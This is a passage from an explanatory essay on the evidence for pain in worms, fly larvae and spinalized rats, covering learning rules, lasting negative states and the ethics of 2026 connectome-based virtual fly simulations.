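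According to *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, a minimal model of simple reward and punishment learning needs only two opposed compartments and no recurrent connections.

The minus sign is a convention. If the programmer wrote punishments as +1 and rewards as −1, and made the simulated larva avoid odours with positive predictions, it would behave exactly as before. A real larva's punishment neurons signal punishment by becoming more active, much as its reward neurons do for reward, so they have no minus sign. Punishment and reward differ in which synapses the dopamine changes and in what the output neurons then make the larva do.

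An outcome may not count as negative just because the larva avoids what predicts it, since avoidance may show only that one option is worse than another. Suppose two odours predict −1 and 0, and the program always moves towards the one with the higher prediction. Adding 2 to both outcomes turns them into 1 and 2. The first odour then predicts a small reward instead of a punishment, but the program still makes the same choice, so nobody could tell the difference from its choices.

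Experiments on real flies run into a similar difficulty, because avoidance can come from a missing benefit as well as from harm. *Common microbehavioral “footprint” of two distinct classes of conditioned aversion* compared larvae that avoided an odour because it predicted quinine with larvae that avoided one because it predicted a lack of sugar. Both groups steered away with very similar head movements. *Dopaminergic systems create reward seeking despite adverse consequences* describes hungry adult flies that learned to avoid an odour after researchers merely silenced some of their reward neurons while the flies smelled it.

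A signal's immediate effect on behavior gives a better clue. Toshima and colleagues let larvae choose between a dark half of a dish and a half lit with blue light, which activated most of their dopamine neurons apart from the reward group. All larvae avoid blue light, but these avoided it more than larvae without a light-sensitive channel in those neurons. Activating DAN-d1 or DAN-g1 alone also made larvae slow down and bend. So at least some of these neurons affect the larva's immediate behavior as well as its learning.

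These immediate effects don't always match the learned ones. Toshima and colleagues cite an experiment in which activating a whole group of reward neurons taught adult flies to approach an odour, even though the flies avoided the activation itself. So even functional valence is not a single quantity that a modeller can determine from one neuron.

### Does the teaching signal have to be felt?

Reinforcement-learning agents are programs that adjust their behaviour to get more reward and less punishment. Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of reducing suffering, argued in 2014 that even simple ones already resemble animals closely enough to have very small but nonzero moral importance. They might have a tiny amount of sentience if it comes in degrees, and he thinks we should allow some chance that they are sentient even if it is all or nothing.

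On Tomasik's view, a simulated larva with the learning rule would qualify. The argument from degrees at least gives a reason why learning might matter, since much of what pleasure and pain do for animals is help them learn from good and bad outcomes. The argument from uncertainty is weaker, because it would apply to almost any system whose sentience we can't rule out. The missing zero also becomes a practical problem on this view, because someone who wants to treat a program well needs to know whether it is suffering or only getting less reward than it could, and its choices may not show which.

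Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who study the evolution of consciousness, set a much higher standard, an open-ended form of associative learning that they call "unlimited associative learning". An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of stimuli, connect a cue with an outcome that comes after a gap, and revise a cue's value when circumstances change. It can also build on earlier learning, for example by learning to fear a new cue that is paired with one it already fears. Ginsburg and Jablonka treat this kind of learning as a marker of consciousness, not as a feeling in itself, because they think a nervous system that can do all of this must also have the features that make up a minimal form of consciousness.

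The rule above falls well short of that standard, and the larval experiments described here don't test whether larvae meet it, since they mostly link single odours to single outcomes. But a programmer could add some of the missing abilities with little extra code. For example, odour B might come just before odour A, which already has a prediction of −0.875. If the program treats A's prediction as B's outcome, B's weight falls to about −0.44 after one pairing, although no punishment ever followed B directly. An animal with this ability might have a much richer system that evolved to support it, whereas a program might need only one more line of code.

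Key and colleagues think punishment learning doesn't require feeling. On their account, the larva's dopamine neurons are comparators that subtract the mushroom body's prediction from the incoming noxious signal and pass on the difference. They write that "associative learning can occur below the threshold of consciousness", so in their view such learning isn't evidence of pain.

The table gives some support to separating the teaching signal from pain. The punishment is −1 every time, but the error shrinks from −1 to −0.25 by the third pairing and would be only −0.125 at the fourth. If the error were the pain, a burn that a larva fully expected wouldn't hurt, yet expected burns do hurt people. In the equation, r is a better candidate for pain because it stays the same, but it is only the input that signals damage, and calling it pain would again equate nociception with pain. It remains open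 whether the error and the input belong to a larger process that is felt.

Key and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, from the fact that flies with no mushroom body, or with their dopamine neurons silenced, still respond normally to noxious stimuli. This shows that the immediate escape doesn't depend on the teaching signal, but a feeling could still depend on it, because withdrawal can continue when pain has gone, as it does in people with spinal injuries.

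### Rats that learn below the brain

A nervous system that learns from punishment but almost certainly feels nothing would be a useful comparison. A rat's severed spinal cord, which can learn to avoid a stimulus, may be an example. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence.

*Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* describes a procedure in which researchers cut a rat's spinal cord in the upper back, which stops signals passing between the brain and the hind legs. The rat rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging free and a wire taped to one paw. Whenever that leg is down, the wire touches salt water and completes a circuit that shocks a muscle in the leg. The shock makes the leg bend, which lifts the wire out of the water and ends the shock.

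At first, the leg lifts by reflex. *Maladaptive spinal plasticity opposes spinal learning and recovery in spinal cord injury* reports that over a 30-minute session the rats learn to keep the leg up, which reduces their exposure to shock. To check that this is learning, researchers test the rats in sets of three. The "master" rat gets a shock when its own leg is down. A "yoked" rat gets a shock whenever the master does, regardless of its own leg's position, and a third rat gets none. *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training* reports that, usually, master rats learn to hold the leg up and yoked rats don't. The shocks alone can't explain this difference, since both rats receive them at the same times.

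In a later test, each rat's shocks depend on the position of its own leg. The master rats learn faster than rats that have never been shocked, while the yoked rats fail to learn even though they can now avoid the shocks. This failure, which might be taken for despair in an intact animal, lasts for more than a day.

The learning rule describes the master's leg about as well as it describes the larva. If x is 1 when the leg is down and r is −1 for the shock, the weight for leaving the leg down falls just as the odour's did. The cord does more in one respect than these larvae had to do in training, because the shock depends on the leg's position, whereas the larvae received the punishment whatever they did.

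Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, use results like these to exclude simple learning as evidence of sentience. They list what plants, isolated spinal cords, mammals and birds without a cerebrum, and unaware humans can do. If a system that feels nothing can do something, the same ability in a fish is not evidence that the fish feels anything. Some of these systems can learn that one stimulus predicts another, sometimes even when there is a gap in time between the two, and some can learn simple responses that avoid a shock. Learning across a gap is therefore poor evidence on its own, even though it is one of the abilities that Ginsburg and Jablonka look for.

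Mason and Lavery acknowledge that the spinal cord's lack of feeling is an assumption. They assume that, in an animal with a brain, whatever the cord can do alone doesn't require consciousness. The rat experiments can't test this, because rats, like human patients, couldn't report pain felt only in the lower cord. The experiments therefore show learning without reported pain. Concluding that there is no pain depends on judging the alternative too hard to believe, since it would mean that some people with spinal injuries have a second sufferer in their lower back.

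That judgement seems right. If learning to avoid a shock were enough for pain, the severed cord would be in pain too. Anyone who rejects that conclusion needs another reason to think that a larva is in pain when it learns to avoid an odour. There may be one, because the larva's mushroom body belongs to a complete animal, while the cord is a fragment of a damaged one. The rat results weaken learning as evidence for pain in larvae, but they are not evidence that larvae feel no pain.

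A simulated larva whose connections never change, like the current virtual flies, can't learn to avoid anything. Adding the learning rule would let it learn and would give odours a functional valence that depended on the program's own history. But if the severed cord feels nothing while it learns, adding the rule would not by itself be a reason to think the program had begun to feel pain.

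## Lasting negative states and other features that might make the difference

Someone with a bad toothache may sleep badly, lose interest in food and snap at other people. These changes come from a *central state*, a condition of the whole nervous system that outlasts its trigger and changes many behaviours at once. A larva's learned avoidance of an odour is different because it depends on a particular cue.

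If worms or flies had a central state with negative valence, they would look much less like bundles of reflexes. Researchers have found better evidence for such states in these animals than for most other features that might separate pain from nociception. But a crude version of such a state is surprisingly easy to program, and so are the other features.

### Four marks of an emotion state

Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, suggest how to look for emotions in animals that can't describe them. They use "emotion" for a central state that causes behaviour, and "feeling" for the conscious experience of that state. In a frightened person, on their account, the central state produces the feeling in parallel with the racing heart and the running away. An animal could have the state whether or not it had the feeling. They propose four marks of such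 a state:

- It persists. Stress hormones can stay high for many minutes after a threat has gone.
- It scales with the stimulus. As a predator gets closer, its prey may switch from freezing to fleeing.
- It has a valence, so opposite states produce opposite behaviour, such as approach and withdrawal.
- It generalizes. A state that one stimulus causes also changes how the animal responds to other stimuli.

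Generalization is probably the most informative of these features for pain. A burned larva's nociceptors stay sensitive for hours and fire faster at higher temperatures, so a change in a single type of sensor can persist and scale. But such a change can't easily explain why an injured animal would behave differently towards food or a mate.

*Animal emotion* gives a reason persistence might evolve. Threats often come in clusters, so an animal that has just met one is more likely to meet another. A larva that a wasp has just stung would benefit from staying on guard for a while, whether or not it felt afraid.

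### Worms that keep fleeing

In *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response*, Ling Fei Tee, Koutarou Kimura and colleagues looked for these marks in the worm. They let worms settle on a small patch of bacteria, where the worms crawled at about 0.1 millimetres a second. They then passed an alternating current through the dish. At 30 volts, the worms sped up to 0.2 or 0.3 millimetres a second and left the food.

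A 5-second shock kept the worms moving fast for about a minute and a half. *Tracking AC Electric Stimulation–Induced Persistent Locomotion Behavior in the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, a protocol for the same test, explains why a short shock is useful. In many worm experiments the stimulus is present throughout, so it could be driving the behaviour the whole time. When the behaviour outlasts a brief shock, something inside the worm must be keeping it going. Five seconds of current didn't measurably warm the dish, so the worms weren't fleeing leftover heat.

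During a 10-minute shock, the worms stayed fast for only about five and a half minutes. Tiredness doesn't seem to explain the slowdown, because worms that received five 30-second shocks with breaks in between kept up their speed for much longer. Tee and colleagues think the worms' senses had adapted to the constant current.

Worms normally slow down on the bacteria they eat. After a shock, they ran just as fast across a dish covered in bacteria as in a dish with one small patch, and their speed didn't change noticeably when they crossed stripes of food. Tee and colleagues take this as a sign of negative valence, because the shock overrode the effect of food, one of the strongest influences on a worm's behaviour.

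This evidence is weaker than the evidence for persistence. A worm might ignore food because its nervous system is stuck in a fast pattern of crawling, and the experiments didn't test whether worms learn to avoid a place or an odour paired with the shock. Tee and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that ignoring food shows generalization, so they use a single observation as evidence for two of the four marks. The evidence for scaling is also mixed. A 75-volt shock could have longer aftereffects than a 30-volt one, but most worms slowed down during the 75-volt shock, and after a full minute of it they didn't speed up at all.

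Mutant worms that couldn't make serotonin, dopamine, octopamine or tyramine reacted almost normally to the shock. But worms with mutations in *egl-3*, a gene that helps to process neuropeptides, kept fleeing for much longer than usual. This suggests that neuropeptides help end the state, and modWorm leaves them out. Nobody has yet identified the neurons that detect the current, so a modeller wouldn't know which simulated neurons to shock. Mutations that impair touch or the chemical senses had little effect on the response.

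### Flies under a shadow

In *Behavioral Responses to a Repetitive Visual Threat Stimulus Express a Persistent State*, Gibson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) exposed adult flies to passing shadows, which may have frightened them. Caltech's *Do fruit flies have emotions* describes a dark paddle that swept over an enclosed arena. The flies ran faster, hopped or occasionally froze, and they did so more after repeated passes. The shadow also drove hungry flies off their food, and they ran around for several seconds before going back. They stayed away longer after more passes.

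The delay is the most interesting result, because by then the shadow had gone and the food was still there. Gibson and colleagues could reproduce the responses mathematically by assuming an internal state that adds up the flies' exposure to shadows and slowly leaks away. In a simple version, a level of alarm A rises by 1 whenever a shadow passes, and between shadows it follows

dA/dt = −A/τ

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that τ is 10 seconds, that shadows pass one second apart, and that a fly returns to the food once A falls below 0.5. After the last shadow, it then stays away for

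t = τ ln(A / 0.5)

After one shadow, A is 1 and the fly returns in about 7 seconds. After five, A is about 4.1 and the fly takes 21 seconds. After ten, A is about 6.6 and it takes 26 seconds.

This is the leak from a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron without the threshold and reset. The main difference is that τ is 10 seconds instead of 20 milliseconds. A single very slow model neuron could therefore make a simulated fly's alarm persist and scale.

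IRCN's *Visual aversion to scary objects* (2023) describes another experiment, which gives clearer evidence of generalization. Calm flies didn't react to a certain visual object, but flies that researchers had threatened with puffs of air ran away from it. The neurons responsible for this change release tachykinin, which also helps to sensitize burned larvae.

Shadows and puffs of air don't injure flies, so these states are closer to fear than to pain. Gibson told Caltech that the shadow experiments can't show whether flies have feelings. *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, which tested flies in a small open arena, includes the same warning about its own results.

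Flies can also appear to give up. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* describes flies that received shocks or heat no matter what they did. They walked less, paused more and eventually stopped trying to escape, and these changes continued after the stress ended. In other experiments, prolonged vibration made flies less likely to start walking, court a mate or respond to something sweet, although they still reacted normally to light. Antidepressants could reverse these effects.

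Adamo (2019), in *Is it pain if it does not hurt?*, doubts that the flies' helplessness resembles depression. In mammals, helplessness spreads to many kinds of behaviour, but in flies it seems to stay tied to the situation that caused it. Even a cockroach leg attached to a cluster of about 1,000 neurons can show something similar, and so can a rat's severed spinal cord. The vibration results are harder to dismiss this way, because several kinds of motivated behaviour changed together.

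### Separate routes for escaping and staying away

In an October 2025 preprint, *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila*, Jessica Jones, John Tuthill and colleagues asked whether an adult fly's nociceptors could cause a lasting change. The larva's class IV neurons survive metamorphosis, and 30 of them spread across the adult's abdomen. The researchers put a light-sensitive channel in one type of sensory neuron at a time, then lit two opposite quarters of the flies' round arena for 30 seconds.

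Activating neurons that sense touch or leg position mostly made flies pause or groom briefly. Activating the abdominal nociceptors made them run, jump and leave the lit quarters, and they went on avoiding those quarters for at least 30 seconds after the light went off. (Activating touch-sensitive bristles on the eye also caused some avoidance, along with a lot of head grooming.)

Jones and colleagues then used maps of the adult nervous system to see where the nociceptors' signals go. Almost half of the nociceptors' synapses in the nerve cord are onto neurons that ascend to the brain. For touch bristles and leg-position sensors, the figure is below 30 percent. The researchers also activated three groups of ascending neurons separately:

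- One group connects to the giant fibres, which trigger take-off. Activating it made flies jump but not avoid the place afterwards.
- Another connects mainly to circuits that control walking. Activating it made flies walk faster, without much jumping or avoidance.
- The last connects to brain areas involved in learned avoidance, including dopamine neurons. Activating it made flies speed up and keep avoiding the place, but didn't make them jump more.

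A simulated animal with only the route to the giant fibres could jump realistically and then walk straight back to whatever had burned it.

It is less clear that staying away reflects a central state. The avoidance grew over successive trials, and the last group's connections to dopamine neurons suggest that the flies may have been learning which part of the arena to avoid. Jones and colleagues think the nociceptors may shift a fly from exploring to being vigilant. Supporting that would require showing that the same flies also behaved differently towards food, mates or unfamiliar objects. The experiments on the ascending neurons only switched them on, so they don't show that flies need these routes when something actually burns them.

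### Control from the brain

When Jones and colleagues activated the nociceptors of headless flies, the flies kicked and groomed their abdomens but never walked in a coordinated way. Intact flies kicked and groomed much less, perhaps because signals from the brain suppress these reflexes while the fly escapes.

A mammal's brain can control its responses to harm by sending signals down to the spinal cord, which is one reason an injured athlete may not notice a wound until the match is over. In *Descending control of nociception in insects?*, Gibbons, Sarlak and Chittka (2022) argue that insects probably have such control too, because they adjust their responses to harm according to the situation and their brains can suppress or strengthen those responses. Adamo mentions an extreme case, an insect species in which the male lets the female eat him while they mate.

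The argument for pain is that an animal with this control over nociception doesn't act on reflex alone. In people, the same kind of control also changes how much an injury hurts. In insects, though, it might adjust only nociception, since a signal that stops a larva from rolling would be useful whether or not pain normally accompanies rolling.

A programmer could add this control to a simulation by multiplying the nociceptors' input by a number between 0 and 1 that depended on what the animal was doing. Adding that step would give us very little reason to think that the program had begun to feel pain.

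### A network that brings everything together

Adamo thinks pain needs much more integration than this. She draws on recordings from patients with electrodes in their brains, who moved a muscle as soon as they felt pain from a laser pulse. Researchers could estimate when the pain began by subtracting the time the movement takes. The insula and the amygdala became active more than 120 milliseconds before the earliest movement, which suggests this activity came before any awareness of pain. On Adamo's account, pain arises a fraction of a second later, when a wider network combines the sensory and emotional signals with memory and other information.

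Insects process nociceptive signals largely in two brain areas, the mushroom bodies and the central complex. The two have no direct connections to each other, and both have few output neurons. A honeybee's mushroom bodies can contain 170,000 internal neurons but only a few hundred output neurons. Adamo concludes that the two areas probably work in parallel, without a network to combine their results.

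She admits that this picture may be incomplete, because the areas are connected indirectly and other parts of the brain that might combine their signals are poorly understood. She also accepts that any brain will seem deficient if it is judged against a human one. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* points out that chimpanzees have the brain areas that people use for speech, but don't speak. Anatomy can therefore be a poor guide to function even in close relatives, and more distant species might use different areas for similar jobs. Roger's case also poses a problem for Adamo's account, because his pain was still unpleasant after he had lost most of his insula and amygdala.

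Adamo also argues that insects would find it hard to meet the energy demands of pain. Neurons use a lot of energy, and even 100 extra would add 0.1 percent to a fly's brain of about 100,000. Robots can behave flexibly with circuits that need few resources and feel nothing, so evolution should have favoured circuits like these.

This argument assumes that pain requires neurons or wiring beyond what useful behaviour already needs. A functionalist would say that pain is what certain useful circuits do, so leaving it out would save no neurons or wiring. The argument also seems to count against pain in mammals, whose neurons need a lot of energy too. Adamo could reply that an extra neuron is proportionately about a million times more of a burden for a fly than for a person, but that difference matters only if pain requires extra neurons or wiring.

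### A model of the body in space

Barron and Klein argue that experience arises from "an integrated simulation of the state of the animal's own mobile body" within its environment (quoted in Farnsworth and Elwood, 2023, *Why it hurts*).

An animal that moves needs something like this to interpret what it senses. If the image of a leaf slides to the left, either the leaf has moved or the animal has turned right, and only an animal that keeps track of its own movements can tell which. Barron and Klein think the midbrain does this in vertebrates and the central complex does much of it in insects. They point out that hungry ants and bees travel to places where they have found food before, whereas a hungry worm mostly wanders until it senses something.

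Such a model could explain why a pain seems to have a location and to belong to someone. An animal with one represents a burn as happening to a particular part of its own body, and food as lying in some direction away from it.

Adamo objects that Barron and Klein rely on an older argument that regions below the cortex are enough for experience in people. She thinks the recordings of human pain now point to a network that includes the cortex. A simpler objection is that a self-driving car also combines signals from many sensors into a model of where it is and what surrounds it, and few people think it has experiences. Barron and Klein could answer that the car's model doesn't include needs like an animal's, but then experience would depend partly on those needs, and the model alone wouldn't be enough.

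The larva is a difficult case for their view, because the fly's central complex forms mostly during metamorphosis. A larva might have a simpler model elsewhere in its brain, but its rolling doesn't show that it does.

### Freedom to choose

Farnsworth and Elwood instead ask what an animal would need pain for. A rule such as "if the skin is hotter than 40°C, roll" works without any unpleasant feeling, and so does a much longer set of rules that takes hunger and past stimuli into account. They argue that pain becomes useful only when an animal predicts the results of several actions and freely chooses among them. Pain then makes an injury hard to ignore without dictating the response, so the animal can still run on a wounded leg if a predator is close.

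To compare an injury with a meal, the animal needs to value both on the same scale. Let f(s, a) be the outcome it predicts from taking action a in situation s, and let Y be the value it gives to that outcome. It then chooses the action for which

Y(f(s, a))

is highest. Suppose some food is worth 3, but staying on it means a burn worth −5. Staying has a total value of −2. If rolling away costs 1, its value is −1, so the animal leaves. If the food were worth 6, staying would be worth +1 and the animal would put up with the burn.

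A short program can make this calculation, but Farnsworth and Elwood wouldn't call that program free. They say that a free choice depends on an evaluation by the whole organism, which a fixed algorithm can't replace. Yet the mechanism they sketch consists of predictions, comparisons and hormone-like signals that raise or lower the thresholds for different actions. To show that this mechanism wouldn't need many neurons, they cite an artificial network that learned to solve a maze with just 70 units. It is hard to see how such a mechanism would differ from an algorithm.

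Farnsworth and Elwood also conclude too quickly that because a strong negative signal is needed, it has to hurt. In the example above, the −5 lowers the total without anybody feeling it. They think that being in the right state of a self-model is what pain feels like, but that is a separate claim about experience, and it doesn't follow from the usefulness of choosing well.

The following table compares these proposals. It leaves out forward models and open-ended associative learning, which other researchers look for.

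| Feature | Who proposes it | Worm | Fly larva | What a simulation would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting negative state | Anderson and Adolphs, as a sign of emotion but not necessarily of feeling | Persistence is clear, the other marks less so | Uncertain, since the best evidence comes from adult flies | A slowly fading variable that changes several behaviours |
| Brain control over nociception | Gibbons and colleagues, as evidence that makes pain more plausible | Signals about food adjust the response to octanol | Yes, descending neurons adjust the strength of escape | A signal that turns nociceptive input up or down |
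| Integrated pain network | Adamo | No known equivalent | Many feedback loops, but no known pain network | Two-way links between nociception, memory, valuation and other senses |
| Model of the body in space | Barron and Klein | No, in their view | Uncertain | A map of the body and its surroundings that updates as the body moves |
| Free choice among actions | Farnsworth and Elwood | Apparently not | Uncertain | Predicted outcomes for each action and a common scale of value |

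### Features that fit in a short program

A programmer could write a basic version of everything in the last column fairly quickly. The alarm variable A would be enough for a lasting negative state. It could rise after any simulated threat, fade over several seconds, suppress feeding and make the simulated fly quicker to jump. That program would have all four of Anderson and Adolphs's marks, if valence means functional valence.

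Anderson and Adolphs say that a robot doesn't have a central state just because it imitates emotional behaviour, although they allow that approximations to such states might one day run on computers. But A is a state inside the program that causes several kinds of behaviour, so it is more than an imitation. Either A counts as a central state, in which case having one is very weak evidence of feeling, or it doesn't, in which case the four marks leave out something important.

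Adamo describes robots that already behave in similar ways. One robot, which had to both feed and survive, normally accepted low-quality food but accepted only the best when it detected a predator. Honeybees that have been vigorously shaken similarly become more likely to reject an ambiguous odour, which some researchers interpret as pessimism. Another robot, modelled on a rat and programmed to feel "discomfort" when wet, learned to solve the water maze that laboratories use for real rats. Characters in the video game *Fallout 4* limp and guard their wounds, whereas adults of several insect species walk on damaged legs.

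These examples don't make the same behaviour worthless as evidence in animals. The value of a marker depends on how much more often it appears in creatures that feel pain than in creatures that don't. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80 percent of animals that can feel pain show a certain lasting state, and that 20 percent of animals that can't feel pain show it too. Someone who gave an animal a 10 percent chance of being able to feel pain and then found the state should raise that chance to

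(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31 percent

Now suppose a programmer deliberately builds the state into a program. The program will show the state whether or not it feels anything, so both percentages become 100, and the 10 percent chance stays at 10 percent.

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call a related difficulty the *gaming problem*. A language model learns from human writing, including what people write when they are in pain. It can produce similar words whether or not it feels anything, and without anyone intending to deceive. The digital sphinx's lifelike walking raises the same difficulty.

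Evolution shapes behaviour too, and it sometimes favours misleading displays. Some plovers pretend to have a broken wing to lure predators away from their nests. But worms didn't evolve to flee after shocks in order to meet scientists' criteria. Evolution has also produced at least one species that feels pain, humans, whose lasting negative states often come with feelings. That gives some reason to take similar states seriously in other animals, though less in a worm than in a monkey. It gives very little reason to do so in a robot whose designer copied only the behaviour.

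### Copying an animal without designing in the marker

A faithful copy of an animal may seem to avoid the gaming problem. Suppose a modeller simulates a complete worm from measurements of its wiring, connection strengths and chemistry, without using any data from the shock experiments. In response to a simulated 5-second shock, the simulated worm flees for a minute and a half and ignores its food. Nobody programmed or trained it to respond this way.

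This would be strong evidence that the copy was accurate, but much weaker evidence about whether it felt anything. Searle, a supporter of integrated information theory and a functionalist would all expect an accurate enough copy to flee, so the fleeing couldn't settle their disagreement about whether a program can be in pain. It also wouldn't help show that living worms feel pain, because researchers already knew that living worms flee.

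There would still be a stronger case that the copy is in pain than that a program with one alarm variable is. According to functionalism, an accurate enough copy of the worm would be in pain if the worm was. This reasoning doesn't extend to the program, because it reproduces one effect of the worm's organization and leaves out nearly all the rest.

A modeller could easily build the marker back in by adjusting the connections until the simulated worm kept running for 90 seconds. To guard against this, the modeller could leave the shock data out of the fitting and write down the model's predictions before comparing them with real worms. The *egl-3* mutants would provide an especially good test. If the simulated worm, like the real mutants, fled for longer with its neuropeptides disabled, that would be hard to explain by a timer added to keep it running.

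## The virtual flies of 2026 and how to treat a model under doubt

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. By September, hobbyists were running simulated fly brains inside video games, some of which let players punish the fly. A few people who saw this worried that the flies might be suffering. These programs are poor candidates for pain, but programmers will probably build much fuller models before anyone can show whether a program feels anything, and they will have to decide how to treat those models.

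### Eon's fly

Eon used FlyWire, a connectome of the adult fly's brain, to control a simulated body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), put the fly's "behavior accuracy" at 91 percent and said it needed only four things: the graph of connections, weights based on the number of synapses, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and leaky integrate-and-fire neurons.

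The neuron model comes from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues. Patrick Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) explains that every neuron in that model has the same threshold and time constant, and that a single number, found by trial and error, scales every connection. None of Andregg's four ingredients provides plasticity (lasting change in the synapses), an internal state such as hunger, or hormones. Two days after the announcement, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) called the fly "still very much a work-in-progress".

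FlyWire has a more basic gap where pain is concerned, because it maps the brain but not the nerve cord, where the nociceptors in an adult fly's abdomen make their first connections. A programmer who wanted to simulate a burn to a FlyWire fly's abdomen would have to activate neurons in the brain directly.

Andregg has reportedly said that nobody knows what the fly's experience is. That is strictly true, as it is of a living fly, but it suggests that the simulated fly has experiences, and nothing in the four ingredients supports that. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes research on brain emulation, responded to the publicity by calling for careful definitions and agreed tests of success before anyone says "uploaded". Such tests would help, but a test of behaviour would not settle whether the simulated fly feels pain, because it could pass perfectly and feel nothing.

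### What a shock button is connected to

A map of a male fly's central nervous system came out in *Cell* and *Current Biology* on 3 September 2026 (Live Science, *New map of a male fly central nervous system*). It includes the nerve cord, so a simulation based on it can in principle carry a signal from the abdomen to the brain and back to the legs. Anyone can download the map, and within weeks there were hundreds of demos.

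One of them, reported as "Kick the Fly", lets players hit, burn, shock and freeze a fly. In such a program, a "burn" might only play an animation of a fly twitching. It might instead inject current into the neurons that the map labels as nociceptors and let the resulting activity reach the motor neurons. Or it might skip the nociceptors and stimulate neurons that signal punishment. The player would see much the same thing each time, but only the second version would simulate nociception.

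A better-documented demo takes the last of these routes. The software engineer Alex Wormuth is training a simulated fly brain to play the shooting game *Doom*. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* quotes Wormuth as explaining that each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and that damage in the game stimulates two dopamine cells, called PPL101, "as reinforcement". Neurons of this type help to signal punishment in adult flies, so the setup is close to the larval experiments in which light on a dopamine neuron replaced a real punishment. The simulated fly can learn from being shot only if the dopamine changes its synapses. Either way, the teaching signal does not come from an injury, and a teaching signal on its own is weak evidence of pain.

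*FlyJack*, in which a fly plays blackjack, comes with an unusually frank list of what is real. The wiring and the spiking simulation are real, but the leg gestures are hand-written animations. The synapses never change, and only a simple readout, which turns brain activity into a decision to take a card or stop, was trained. Each decision replays brain activity from one of five simulation runs that the developers computed beforehand.

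If someone built a torture game from recordings in the same way, a player who pressed "burn" a thousand times would replay a few old runs a thousand times. If running the simulation could cause pain, the pain would have occurred when the developers first ran it. Replaying a recording involves none of the causes and effects that a functionalist thinks pain consists of.

At the other extreme, *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a simulation of all 166,700 neurons that drives the legs of a small walking machine. A webcam supplies its vision, and motion sensors on the machine feed back into the simulated fly's balance organs and leg-position sensors. Most demos lack this closed loop, including, according to the project's documentation, the *Doom* fly and a similar *Super Mario 64* fly. But if somebody kicked the machine, the simulated fly would sense only movement. Its balance organs would respond,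 and so would its neurons for approaching objects if the webcam caught the foot coming. The simulation includes the fly's nociceptors, but no sensor is connected to them.

*FLYBRAIN LAB*, a game listed on game.press, gives the player two buttons, "dopamine" and "shock". According to its advertisement, the fly has moods, remembers what the player punished it for and may start sabotaging its tasks if offended. The designer had a commercial reason to make the moods look convincing, so the gaming problem fully applies to these apparent signs of learning and a lasting negative state.

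### Denial, unease and a sliding scale

Mineault wrote partly in reply to a Reddit user who had suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly. "We have not uploaded flies, virtual fly brains are not conscious," he answered, and he said no fly is being tormented. His reasons are mostly technical. Most of the demos whose source code he could find don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. One developer, whose fly plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, admitted that it had overlearned one track and made little use of what it saw. Other projects train a flexible program on top of the connectome, or adjust the connectome itself until the fly performs, which makes the original wiring irrelevant. (The digital sphinx, which puts a worm's network in a fly's body, was designed to show this.) Even an unmodified connectome leaves out how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal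 takes, and the electrical properties of each neuron.

These are good reasons to reject the word "uploaded", but they don't quite show that the programs aren't conscious. A missing link between sensation and movement can't rule out pain by itself, because patients who had surgery under curare couldn't move but still felt pain. The missing strengths and delays are a better argument. The programs should worry only someone who thinks the right organization is enough for pain, and that person has no reason to think these programs have it. So Mineault is very probably right, though he sounds more certain than anyone can be.

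In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, Matt Webb (2026) agrees that the simulated fly is unlikely to be sentient but still feels that something is wrong. He thinks sentience comes in degrees, with ants only just above rocks, and that a connectome captures something essential about the fly. He compares the fly to a brick wall, which consists of bricks, mortar and pattern. This comparison slightly weakens his case, since the downloaded connectome supplies only the pattern.

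His other reasons don't depend on the fly feeling anything. The connectome came from a living animal, and if people treat it as a toy, he wonders what they will do with one from a cat or a human baby. He also thinks there is a small chance that sentient software will one day descend from something like it. He doesn't want the experiments to stop. He says that would be absurd when scientists have bred and killed uncountable millions of real flies. He asks for respect, gratitude and perhaps forgiveness. That seems reasonable, but it is advice about the character of the people playing, and it gives no guidance about which simulated neurons they may stimulate.

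In *Trym Braathen's Quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Braathen leans towards giving a simulated fly moral consideration because researchers "fully copied the brain", so it should in theory feel pleasure and pain. Braathen is unsure, partly because the simulation may not process information all the time as a living fly does. Braathen also raises the more hopeful possibility that simulations might replace billions of flies in laboratories. Nobody has fully copied a fly's brain, but if someone had, Braathen's conclusion would be fair, at least for a functionalist.

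Copying more of an animal accurately should add to a simulation's moral weight only when the copied parts are ones that pain depends on, and researchers disagree about which those are. Counting every part would avoid a sudden jump from no moral weight to full moral weight, and would explain why a nearly complete fly deserves more thought than an escape circuit. But it could also rank simulations wrongly. The *Fly Brain Minecraft* mod omits every connection with fewer than five synapses, which leaves about 6.3 million, according to *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026). The walking machine's simulation has 25.6 million, so it is the fuller copy by that count. Yet neither includes neuromodulators, and a model with fewer connections and working neuromodulators might be much closer to whatever matters for pain. A modeller could also perfect the fly's visual system,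 which contains a large share of its neurons, without making the simulation any more capable of being hurt.

### Sandberg's assumption and Birch's precaution

Anders Sandberg, who writes about the ethics of new technologies, proposed in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) that people should assume an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. Under this rule, anything that would be wrong to do to a laboratory mouse would also be wrong to do to an emulated one. He argues that being cruel to a program that feels is a much worse mistake than wasting some effort on being kind to one that doesn't.

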